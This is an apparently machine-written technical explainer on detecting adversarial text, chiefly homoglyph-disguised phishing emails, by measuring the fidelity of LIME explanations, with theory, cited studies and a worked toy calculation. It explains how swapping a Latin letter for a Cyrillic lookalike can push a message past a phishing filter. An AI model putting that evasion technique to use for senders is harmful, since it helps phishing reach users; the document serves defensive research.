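# Detecting adversarial inputs by the fidelity of LIME-style explanations, and where the method fails

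## How a local explanation is made, and three meanings of fidelity

Explanation-based detection is a proposed way to find text that someone has altered to fool a classifier. A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as phishing and legitimate for an email, or toxic and acceptable for a comment. Mail filters and moderation systems depend on text classifiers, so people who want to get past them have a reason to look for wordings that the classifier misjudges.

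A phishing filter trained on many messages like "Please verify your password or lose your account today" will likely give this one a high phishing probability. If the sender replaces the "a" in "password" with the Cyrillic letter "а", a homoglyph (a character that looks the same on a screen but has a different code), the reader notices nothing. But the filter receives a string that may never have occurred in its training data, and the phishing probability may drop below the level at which the filter blocks the message.

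An adversarial input is one altered on purpose so that the classifier errs while a person still reads it as before. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) defines an adversarial example for a classifier f and a text x as any x′ with S(x, x′) ≥ θ and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where S measures similarity and θ is a threshold fixed in advance. This definition requires only a change of class, which is slightly weaker than requiring an error, since the classifier could have been wrong about x to begin with.

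Explanation methods list the words that drove one prediction, and the idea under test is to use such lists to detect adversarial inputs. If the filter labels the altered message "legitimate" because of "please" and "today", the list should look odd to anyone who knows phishing, and that oddness could flag the message even if nobody has seen the trick before.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known method of this kind, and its inventors had a similar use in mind. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The paper also describes an experiment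 with simulated users who distrust a prediction if it depends on features marked as untrustworthy.

Detecting attacks requires more than this. The newsgroup classifier's training data had a fault that could affect any post, whereas an attack causes an error on a single input to a classifier that may otherwise be sound. A filter that handles thousands of messages also cannot wait for a person to look at each list, so a number has to replace the judgment that a list looks odd. That number is usually called fidelity, a word the literature uses for at least three different quantities.

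### LIME for text, step by step

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the procedure as the public software carries it out. LIME first lists the distinct words of the text. The example message has nine words but eight distinct ones, because "your" occurs twice. For each altered copy, the software draws a number s from 1 to 8 with equal probability and deletes s distinct words at random. Deleting "your" removes both instances. A vector z′ of eight ones and zeros records which words remain. The default is 5,000 copies, but eight words allow only 255 different ones, so most copies of a short message are repeats. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Which LIME should I trust?* that some versions replace deleted words with a placeholder such as "UNK". This choice can matter because a classifier may react to the placeholder itself.

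The classifier then scores every copy. LIME needs the probability of one chosen class here, since a bare label would hide small changes.

Next, each copy receives a weight according to its closeness to the original. For text the software computes the cosine distance between the copy's vector z′ and the vector of all ones, and turns it into a weight with a bell-shaped function. Mardaoui and Garreau observe that the result depends only on the share t of distinct words that the copy has lost:

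$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth ν sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Its default is 0.25 (25 in the software, which multiplies the distance by 100), and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In the eight-word example, a copy missing one word gets a weight of 0.97, one missing four gets 0.50 and one missing seven gets 0.04. Even after weighting, the average copy lacks 2.7 of the eight words, so "local" is a loose description. The distance also doesn't depend on what the words mean, so deleting "password" counts the same as deleting "or".

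LIME then fits a simple model, called the surrogate model, to the weighted copies to approximate the classifier around this one input. The surrogate is a linear sum with one coefficient per word and a constant. Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K words with the Lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak coefficients to zero, then estimate their coefficients by least squares. The software instead uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. With 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, that penalty has little effect.

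The coefficients are the explanation. A positive coefficient means that the word's presence raises the probability of the chosen class, and a negative one means that it lowers it. With two classes, the coefficients for "legitimate" are simply those for "phishing" with the signs reversed. (Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, in the limit of many copies, the coefficients are linear in the classifier's output, and the two probabilities add up to one.)

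Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

- x is the input and ξ(x) its explanation.
- f is the classifier, seen as a function that returns the probability of the class under explanation.
- g is a candidate surrogate, and G is the family from which LIME chooses it. For text, G contains linear models over the presence and absence of words.
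- π_x is the closeness weight.
- L is the mismatch between f and g around x. LIME uses the weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies, $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where z is the altered text and z′ its vector of ones and zeros.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text it is infinite if g uses more than K words and zero otherwise, so it works as a hard limit on the length of the list.

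"Argmin" means the g for which the total is smallest.

The vector z′ limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image regions can explain that label, because the tone is in all of them. Similarly, in text the unit is the whole word, so LIME can show that the altered "pаssword" has a coefficient near zero, but it can't show that a single foreign letter is the cause.

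SHAP is the main alternative to LIME. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) divide a prediction among its features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added to a subset of the others, taken over all subsets with fixed weights. These values add up exactly to the difference between the output and a baseline, which for text can be the output for an empty string, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes. LIME's coefficients don't necessarily do so. Lundberg and Lee also show that a LIME-style regression yields Shapley values if it drops the penalty Ω and weights the copies in one particular way, a version they call Kernel SHAP.

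### Three quantities under one name

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the classifier's predictions, and lists several metrics that test it in different ways. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports "explanation fidelity" as ROC and precision-recall scores, which require a set of correct answers to compare against. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that researchers have measured faithfulness, a near-synonym of fidelity, in several ways that are not equivalent. For detecting adversarial inputs, these measures fall into three groups.

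**Surrogate fit** is how closely the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. This is the sense that Ribeiro and colleagues intend by "local fidelity", and the one behind the "fidelity issue" in the survey by Knab and colleagues. The loss L already measures it, but L depends on how much the probabilities vary, so two messages are hard to compare. The usual remedy is to divide by the total variation:

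$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2}{\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-\bar f)^2}$$

Here f̄ is the weighted mean of the classifier's outputs. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches every copy exactly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, also belongs here. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the coefficients predict and the change that the classifier produces. Neither measure depends on a judgment about which words should matter.

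**Deletion fidelity** is the change in the prediction after someone removes or masks the words that the explanation ranks highest. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, give the standard formulas. Let j be the predicted class, m(x)_j its probability, and r the set of top-ranked words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

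$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the explanation's top-ranked words are removed, and a large drop is evidence that the explanation is faithful. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a small drop is better. Comprehensiveness can be negative, which means the classifier became more confident without the words that supposedly explained its prediction.

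Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how many of the top-ranked words are used. DeYoung and colleagues also average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. That suits long documents, but in an eight-word message the first three percentages amount to less than one word, so a fixed number such as two or three makes more sense. Many tools rank words by the size of the coefficient and ignore its sign, but removing a word with a large negative coefficient raises the probability of the predicted class, j. The ranking should therefore include only words that push the prediction towards j.

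In an attacked message, j is the wrong class. High comprehensiveness then means that LIME has correctly found the words that led to the wrong prediction. The formula does not penalise this error, and deletion fidelity can rise under attack.

**Feature agreement** is the overlap between the explanation's top words and a reference set. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines it for two explanations of the same prediction, and the formula carries over if a list R of reference keywords, the words on which a sound prediction of a class should rest, takes the place of the second explanation:

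$$\text{FA}_k = \frac{|\text{top}_k \cap R|}{k}$$

The data scientists interviewed for that paper typically looked at the top five to ten features, which is a reasonable range for k. The Jaccard index is a stricter relative, because it also counts the reference words that the explanation missed:

$$J = \frac{|\text{top}_k \cap R|}{|\text{top}_k \cup R|}$$

Suppose the top five words include three of the four keywords in a message. Then FA is 3/5 and J is 3/6. If the message had only two keywords, FA could not exceed 2/5 even for a sound prediction, so when a message has fewer than k keywords, a fair score divides by the number of keywords instead. DeYoung and colleagues apply similar formulas to passages marked by people, including an F1 score that balances precision (the share of selected tokens that are correct) and recall (the share of correct tokens that are selected).

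Top-k overlap can miss an attack because it ignores the signs of the coefficients. *The Disagreement Problem* selects the top k words by the size of their coefficients alone, and offers sign agreement as a separate, stricter measure that counts a shared word only if it pushes in the same direction in both explanations. The altered example still contains "verify" and "account", which may still push strongly towards phishing, though no longer enough to determine the prediction. In an explanation of the label "legitimate", they would then have large negative coefficients, rank in the top five by size, and count as agreement with a list of phishing keywords. The overlap can therefore look normal even though the prediction is wrong.

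Low agreement is also ambiguous. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which match what people would point to, from faithful ones, which match what the classifier used. When agreement is low, the classifier may have relied on the wrong words, or LIME may have misreported the words the classifier used. Surrogate fit and deletion fidelity help to rule out misreporting by LIME, but they do not measure whether the words are the right ones. The original idea, that a wrong basis for a prediction should show in its explanation, therefore concerns only agreement.

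### Where the reference keywords come from

People can mark the words that support a label, as annotators did for each document in ERASER. An incoming email won't have been marked, so a detector has to turn existing marks into one list of words per class. *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), a study of adversarial prompts for image generators, has annotators judge each of LIME's ten highest-scored words in the context of the full text instead of using a list. They grade the explanation poor if fewer than 50% of the words are right, fair if at least 50% but under 80% are, and high if 80% or more are. This handles words whose meaning depends on their neighbours, but a person has to review every explanation.

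An easier way is to use the words that occur much more often in one class of the training data than in the other. This can mislead, as in the newsgroup example, where "Posting" would be near the top of any such list for "Atheism" and an explanation that named it would be scored as sound.

The remaining source is an interpretable model. To check LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that use at most ten features for any one input, so they knew exactly which features were behind each prediction. A detector could use such a model's most heavily weighted words. But if the model was trained on the same data as the classifier, it may have learned the same spurious correlations.

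Whatever its source, the list can belong to the predicted class or to a class that the operator suspects. If it belongs to the predicted class, low agreement is suspicious. This works poorly when the prediction is "legitimate", because ordinary mail can be about anything and has no characteristic words, so agreement is low for honest messages too. If the list belongs to the suspected class, high agreement is suspicious, as when a message labelled legitimate has an explanation full of phishing keywords, all with negative coefficients. But this version works only as far as the attacker has left recognisable keywords in the text. The altered "pаssword" matches no entry on a list in Latin letters unless the detector first converts lookalike characters to a standard form.

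*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity* uses yet another reference, the explanation of the unaltered text, and measures its distance from the explanation of the altered text. This is useful in a laboratory, but a working filter can't make the comparison because it never sees the original.

### From a score to a detector

Any of these quantities can be made into a detector in the same way. The designer first converts it into a suspicion score s(x) that is higher for stranger inputs: 1 − R² for surrogate fit, the negative of comprehensiveness for deletion fidelity, 1 − FA for agreement with the predicted class, and the signed overlap itself for agreement with a suspected class. The designer then computes the score on ordinary inputs that were not used in the design, and sets the threshold τ so that only a tolerable share of them, say 5%, score above it. The system flags any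 new input with s(x) > τ, and can then reject it, pass it to a person or run a slower check.

Much of this approach's appeal is that it needs no examples of attacks, but it does assume that the ordinary inputs resemble future traffic. A separate threshold for each predicted class is prudent, since phishing messages and ordinary mail will differ in keyword agreement even when nobody attacks. With LIME's default settings, explaining each message takes 5,000 classifier queries. Deletion fidelity adds one or a few more, and surrogate fit and agreement add none.

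The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{ordinary inputs flagged}}{\text{all ordinary inputs}}$$

Its counterpart, the detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. Lowering τ raises both, and the curve that plots one against the other for every possible τ is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The area under it, the ROC AUC, equals the chance that a random adversarial input has a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half:

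$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{adv} > s_{ord}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{adv} = s_{ord})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Feature agreement with k = 5 takes only six values, so ties are common and there are few thresholds to choose from. A designer who wants a false positive rate of 5% may have to settle for 2% or 15%.

An AUC well below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. A designer could reverse the score if every attack shifted it in the same direction. When some attacks raise the score and others lower it, the designer cannot choose a direction in advance, and a single threshold will miss one kind or the other.

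The AUC also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive in a day and ten are adversarial. A detector with a 5% false positive rate flags about 500 benign messages, so even if it catches all ten attacks, only about one in fifty flagged messages is adversarial.

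## Theory: what a good surrogate fit does and does not show

The suspicion score 1 − R² would be worth using if a high R² meant the explanation lists the words the classifier relied on, and a low R² meant it lists the wrong ones. Published theory supports a restricted form of the first claim, under a condition that LIME doesn't meet, and doesn't support the second.

### What the coefficients converge to

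Two runs of LIME on the same text give slightly different coefficients, because each run deletes different words. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and they derive a formula for those values. It becomes readable if the text has many distinct words and the bandwidth ν is so large that all copies count equally. The coefficient of word j is then approximately

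$$\beta_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ present}]\right)$$

where d is the number of distinct words and E[f | j present] is the classifier's average output over the copies that still contain word j. A word gets a high coefficient if the output is higher on copies that contain it than on copies that contain a typical other word.

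If a classifier returns 1 when one particular word is present and 0 otherwise, its average output is 1 on copies that contain that word and 2/3 on copies that contain some other given word, since a copy that has kept one word has probably kept many. Three times the difference is 1, so LIME gives the deciding word a coefficient of 1 and the rest a coefficient of 0, which is correct. If the classifier requires two words to be present, each gets about 0.5, and if it requires three, each gets about 0.3. All other words stay near zero.

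Mardaoui and Garreau also test a small decision tree that returns 1 if a text contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". In the same limit, LIME's coefficients are 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words. They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a restaurant review of 35 distinct words, and the results closely matched their theory. For a classifier that adds up weighted TF-IDF values (a word's frequency in the text, scaled up if the word is rare elsewhere), LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's weight for that word and the word's TF-IDF value.

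These are good results for LIME, but the analysis leaves out the step in which LIME selects K words. The convergence theorem also requires a number of copies that grows with d⁹ and e^(10/ν²), and at the default ν of 0.25 the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for 5,000 copies, and the support for the default settings comes from the experiments.

The bandwidth can also change the sign of a word's coefficient. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" has a negative coefficient at ν ≈ 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, for the same text and classifier. A detector that counts only words whose coefficients favour the predicted class would include "came" at one setting and drop it at the other.

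### Average error and error on matching cases

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study how far a good fit justifies trusting an explanation, though their theory does not concern R² directly. They describe an input x as a list of d yes-or-no features, coded +1 and −1, and a classifier f that returns a number between −1 and +1. A neighbour z of x is a copy in which each feature flips with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)). On average, half of the features flip at σ = 0 and about 27% at σ = 1. An explanation is a vector w of coefficients, at most k of them nonzero. The loss is ℓ(y, y′) = (y − y′)²/4, which for two labels is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ.

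The fidelity error averages the surrogate's mistakes over the whole neighbourhood:

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(w \cdot z,\; f(z))\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this is the numerator in the R² formula without the denominator. The relevance error covers only part of the neighbourhood:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(z),\; f(x)) \mid w \cdot z = w \cdot x\right]$$

The condition w·z = w·x selects the neighbours z that get the same surrogate score as x. Unless some coefficients cancel, these are the neighbours that share every named feature with x. For a classifier with two labels, the relevance error R is the chance that such a neighbour gets a different label from x. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a loan, where the explanation names an income of at least 65,000 and a low debt ratio. If the bank would refuse 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions,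 the relevance error is 0.02. For a phishing message, it would be the share of copies that keep all the named words but get a different verdict.

Relevance error is related to sufficiency, which is measured by deleting everything except the named words at once. An operator could estimate something close to relevance error from the copies that LIME has already scored, because in a long text about one copy in six, or roughly 830 out of 5,000, still contains all of five named words.

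The two errors are linked by a lemma. It applies only if the explanation is anchored, meaning that the surrogate reproduces the classifier's output exactly at the input itself, w·x = f(x). For any anchored explanation with at most k nonzero coefficients,

$$R(w) \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \, F(w)$$

The relevance error is at most the fidelity error times a factor that shrinks as the neighbourhood gets tighter. With five features, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3.

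Let A be the set of matching neighbours. An anchored surrogate always outputs f(x) on A, so its average error there is exactly R. The total error F is therefore at least R times the probability of A. That probability is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k), the chance that all k named features keep their values, and dividing by this bound gives the lemma.

The bound does not let us infer a high relevance error from a high fidelity error, because the surrogate may be accurate on A and poor everywhere else. So even for anchored explanations, a bad fit does not show that the named features are wrong.

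The lemma doesn't cover LIME because LIME isn't anchored. Its regression spreads the error over all copies and need not be exact at x. Suppose f(x) = +1, but 60% of the neighbours that share the named features get −1. An anchored surrogate must output +1 on all of them, so its average loss is 0.6. An unanchored surrogate can output −0.2 instead, which lowers the loss to 0.24. Its fit looks much better, but the relevance error is 0.6 in both cases, and the unanchored surrogate gives x the wrong sign.

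Koriche and colleagues measured how often this matters on 16 tabular datasets, with a neural network for each, ten inputs per dataset, five features per explanation and 5,000 neighbours. LIME missed the anchor in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases the gap was larger than 1, enough to put the input in the wrong class. They compared LIME with an exact solver that enforces anchoring:

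| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored solver | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |

On Credit Approval, LIME fit equally well but had six times the relevance error. On Nomao, it fit better but still had a higher relevance error. LIME had the higher relevance error on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, and its advantage in fit grew with the size of its gap at x (correlation 0.92).

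The solver was built to do well on relevance, so its higher scores aren't surprising. Scores also vary widely between inputs (LIME's 0.405 on Nomao has a standard deviation of 0.244), so the solver's consistent advantage across 15 datasets is better evidence than the result on any single one. None of them is a text dataset.

These fits weren't excellent either, since with two labels a fidelity error of 0.107 means an average R² of at most 0.57. Let p be the share of matching neighbours whose label differs from that of x. A variation on the proof shows that any surrogate with k features, anchored or not, has a fidelity error of at least p(1 − p) times the probability of A. For a very good fit, such as a fidelity error of 0.01 with five features and σ = 1, p must therefore be below about 5% or above about 95%. In the first case the explanation is sound. In the second, x is an exception to its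 own explanation, since nearly every neighbour that shares the named features gets the other label.

A detector can tell the two cases apart with almost no extra computation by comparing the surrogate's output at x with the classifier's. That check might catch an attack that depends on one exact combination of words. It would probably miss one that disguises a single keyword, because every copy of the altered message also lacks the genuine keyword, so the classifier's outputs on the copies match its output on x.

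### Words that work together

A linear surrogate has one coefficient per word, so it cannot represent how one word's effect depends on another. For example, adding "never" to "tell us your password" reverses the meaning of the other words.

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) applies LIME to a classifier that returns 1 only if "very" and "good" both occur. LIME gives the two words equal weight and the others almost none. The paper reasonably treats this as a success, since LIME has found the words that matter. But a classifier that added 0.5 for each word would get the same explanation if LIME weighted all perturbed copies of the text equally. Only the fit would differ. For a long text, it is 1 for the additive classifier and 0.75 for the one that needs both words (0.81 at the default bandwidth). If the classifier needs three words together,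 the fit falls to 0.6, though the explanation names exactly the right words in all three cases.

Negation can do more harm than that. Suppose a sentiment classifier returns 0.5 for a neutral text, 0 if "bad" occurs without "not", and 1 if both words occur. "Not" alone changes nothing. Given a long text that contains both words once, LIME's coefficients and fit depend on the bandwidth as follows:

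| Bandwidth ν | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "bad" | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | close to 1 |

The last row matches the effect of deleting one word from the original, where removing "not" lowers the output by 1 and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.5. At the default setting, "bad" looks almost irrelevant and could easily drop out of a top-five list. A smaller bandwidth would fix this example, but it would also leave fewer copies with much weight, which makes the coefficients noisier.

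### Copies that nobody would write

LIME measures fit on copies of the original text that lack about a third of its words on average. For example, "Please verify your password or lose your account today" might become "Please verify password account today", or something more garbled. A classifier trained on whole emails has had no chance to learn how to handle such fragments, but it still returns a probability for each one, and R² measures how well the surrogate reproduces those probabilities.

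Sarpong and Commey list altered inputs that lie outside the range of natural data among the common failure modes of explanation methods. They trace many such failures to unstated choices, including what it means for a feature to be absent. Methods based on Shapley values can replace an absent feature with a fixed reference, or average over the values it would plausibly take given the remaining features. These two approaches agree only if the features are independent, and the words of a sentence aren't. Deleting a word, as LIME does, is close to the first approach. A surrogate can therefore match the classifier perfectly on fragments and still mislead about its behaviour on real messages. Someone who controls the classifier can also train it to act differently on fragments and real messages.

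A related problem arises when the copies stay too close to the input. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *ABLE* that if an input is far from the decision boundary (the line where the predicted class changes), nearly all of its copies may fall on the same side. The local model can then agree with the classifier on every copy even though its own boundary runs in a very different direction. Their method attacks each copy until its label flips, attacks the result until the label flips back, and fits the local model to these pairs. It had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 combinations of six tabular datasets and three kinds of neural network. It relies on adding small amounts of numerical noise, which has no direct equivalent for words.

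If a phishing filter gives a message a phishing probability of 0.99, most of the perturbed copies may still score above 0.9. A high R² would then show that the surrogate fits small changes in probability between 0.9 and 0.99, but the operator wants to know what would take the message below the blocking threshold.

### A more flexible surrogate

R² also depends on what kind of model LIME fits. *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene) compares LIME's usual ridge regression with a decision tree and a random forest (an average of many trees). The tests covered four network traffic classifiers trained on 32 features, with 5,000 altered copies of the input per explanation and five methods of generating them. The decision tree surrogate had an R² of about 1.000 for all four classifiers under three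 of the five methods. The random forest's R² was often above 0.90. Ridge regression's sometimes fell below 0.20, with a low of 0.047 for XGBoost, a classifier built from many small trees.

The paper concludes that tree surrogates give more faithful explanations. Part of the gain is probably real, since trees can represent interactions that ridge regression can't. But a tree with no depth limit can also memorise the copies it is fitted to, and the paper describes no test on fresh copies that would show how much of the gain comes from each. It explains only three traffic records, each from a different class.

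An unrestricted tree can memorise a classifier's outputs on copies of a short text. If a message has eight distinct words, the tree can give each of the 255 possible copies its own branch and reach an R² of exactly 1 for any classifier, even one that assigns every copy a random number. A linear surrogate with eight coefficients would reach about 0.03 on that random classifier. R² is informative for a linear surrogate because the surrogate is too simple to fit every classifier well.

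The study also includes a case where the surrogate fitted almost perfectly, but repeated runs selected partly different features. With a decision tree as both classifier and surrogate, and Gaussian noise to generate the copies, R² was about 1.000. The top ten features from repeated runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.71, or about eight shared features out of ten. Tree surrogates also have a practical drawback for text. Their usual importance scores have no sign, so a detector could not use them to determine whether a keyword pushed towards phishing or away from it.

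### What follows for a detector

A high fit does not guarantee that the surrogate names the right features, for two reasons. First, the surrogate may be accurate on average but wrong about the input itself, as in the relevance results, or so flexible that its accuracy means nothing. Second, even a linear, anchored and accurate surrogate names the words the classifier used, and in an attacked message those may be the wrong ones. If a sender disguises "password", a classifier that adds up word scores loses one term from its sum but stays as linear as before, so R² should change little.

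A low R² usually comes from a curved decision surface, so we can't infer wrong features from a poor fit. The classifier that needs both "very" and "good" has an R² of 0.75 or 0.81 even when the explanation is perfect. Honest messages with negations or set phrases will often score as low, and a threshold that lets them through will also let through attacks with the same fit.

An attack may improve the fit. Many classifiers convert a sum of scores into a probability with an S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight around 0.5 and bends towards 0 and 1. An obvious phishing message falls on the flat upper end, where a linear surrogate fits poorly. A sender who alters it just enough to pass the filter moves it towards the straight part. The score 1 − R² would then drop, so the detector would rate the altered message as less suspicious than the original.

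## A worked calculation: one phishing message with a changed keyword

This toy example, with invented numbers, shows how surrogate fit, deletion fidelity and feature agreement change when a sender disguises one word. The classifier's logit is −5 plus 2 for each of the keywords "verify", "account" and "password" that appears in the message. Other words have no effect. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts the logit into a phishing probability. A message with all three keywords has a logit of 1 and a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, so the classifier labels it phishing.

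The surrogate is a linear model, as in LIME, but the setup is simpler. Each copy keeps or deletes each keyword, all eight combinations are equally likely, and every copy has the same weight regardless of its distance from the original.

| Keywords left in the copy | Number of copies | Logit | Phishing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 0.047 |
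| 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.007 |

With copies like these, the least-squares coefficient of a word is the average output of the copies that contain it minus the average output of the copies that don't. For "verify" the two averages are

$$\frac{0.731 + 2(0.269) + 0.047}{4} = 0.329 \qquad \frac{0.269 + 2(0.047) + 0.007}{4} = 0.093$$

so the coefficient is 0.236, and by symmetry the other two keywords get the same. Each coefficient β accounts for β²/4 of the variance in the outputs. The three together account for 0.0419 out of a total of 0.0503, which gives R² = 0.83. The explanation is as good as it could be, since it names all three keywords with equal weight, and the missing 0.17 comes entirely from the bend in σ.

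### Case A: the disguised word counts for nothing

The sender now replaces the "e" in "verify" with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it. The classifier has no weight for the altered word, so the logit falls to −1 and the phishing probability to 0.27. The filter labels the message legitimate.

Deleting the disguised word changes nothing, so its coefficient is 0. The outputs now depend only on "account" and "password", whose coefficients are (0.269 − 0.007)/2 = 0.131 each. These two words account for 0.0086 of a total variance of 0.0106, so R² is 0.81. The suspicion score 1 − R² has risen from 0.17 to 0.19, a small increase for a message whose label has changed. Although the score has risen, the raw squared error, which LIME minimises, has fallen from 0.0084 to 0.0020 because the outputs now vary much less.

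The drop in R² is also small when LIME's own deletion rule replaces the simplified copies. For a long text containing the same three keywords, that rule gives an R² of 0.87 before the keyword is changed and 0.86 after. Adding the default closeness weights gives 0.90 and 0.89.

According to the LIME package's documentation, its fitting function returns, among other values, R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original input. Comparing that prediction with the classifier's shows how far apart the two are at the input itself. In the toy example, the surrogate gives the clean message 0.57 against the classifier's 0.73, and the altered message 0.22 against 0.27. The gap shrinks from 0.17 to 0.05, so this check also rates the altered message as more normal than the clean one.

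*On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which the most relevant segment of each sound clip was known. Surrogate fit was only slightly higher on average when LIME picked that segment than when it picked a wrong one, and the two ranges overlapped strongly.

Feature agreement falls further than fit. With R as the three reference keywords and k = 3, agreement is 3/3 for the clean message. After the change, only "account" and "password" have nonzero coefficients, so agreement is 2/3. If another word fills third place in the list, the Jaccard index is 2/4, since the two lists share two of four distinct words.

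A rule that flags messages with an agreement below 0.5 passes this one. The codebook in *Finding a Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* rescales the count when an explanation has fewer than ten scored words, so two out of three would be graded "fair". The Jaccard index is exactly 0.5, so the outcome depends on how the rule treats ties. DeYoung and colleagues count two passages as matching only if their overlap is more than 0.5, so the message would fail under their convention.

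The score can also miss the change if it divides by the number of keywords found in the message. A program that searches for keywords by comparing strings won't match the disguised "verify", so it counts two keywords, finds both in the explanation and reports 2/2.

Deletion fidelity is of little use here because no word supports the label "legitimate". The keywords "account" and "password" both push towards phishing, and the disguised word has no effect. The label comes from the surrogate's constant term, which a list of words doesn't include. If a tool ignores the signs of the weights and deletes both keywords, the probability of "legitimate" rises from 0.73 to 0.99, so comprehensiveness is −0.26.

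That negative value would be suspicious for a message labelled phishing, but it is normal for one labelled legitimate. An honest notice that reads "We changed your account password on Monday" contains the same two working keywords, so it gets the same probability, coefficients, R² and value of −0.26. Any score that depends only on the classifier's outputs will therefore treat the two messages alike, even though only the phishing message contains the disguised string.

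### Case B: the disguised word counts against phishing

An unfamiliar string can have a nonzero weight. As *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) notes, homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones, and a classifier may have learned almost any weight for a rare token. If the classifier starts from −3, the clean message has a logit of 3 and a phishing probability of 0.95. If the disguised "verify" has a weight of −2, the altered message has a logit of −3 − 2 + 2 + 2 = −1 and a probability of 0.27, as in Case A.

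Deleting the disguised word raises the logit by 2, exactly as adding a keyword does, so the eight outputs are the same as for the clean message in Case A, and R² is again 0.83. The clean message in Case B has an R² of 0.96, because its copies spread evenly around a probability of 0.5, where σ is closest to a straight line. So the fit drops here, and by more than in Case A. But a threshold that flags 0.83 would also flag the clean message in Case A, an ordinary phishing message that the filter labels correctly.

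| | Case A, clean | Case A, altered | Case B, clean | Case B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing probability | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Surrogate fit (R²) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Feature agreement | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Drop in the predicted class after deleting its strongest supporting word | 0.46 | no such word | 0.22 | 0.46 |

Deletion is more useful in Case B. The coefficients towards phishing are +0.24 for "account" and "password" and −0.24 for the disguised word, which is in no dictionary and is now the only word supporting the label "legitimate". If the filter deletes it, the logit rises to 1 and the phishing probability returns to 0.73, reversing the verdict.

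The number alone would not have given this away. A comprehensiveness of 0.46 is exactly what the clean message in Case A gets for losing one of its keywords, so a detector that flags low values would pass the altered message. It needs a different rule, such as flagging any message that goes from legitimate to phishing when a single word is removed. (Measurements on real classifiers, taken up later, show that deletion fidelity can move either way under attack.)

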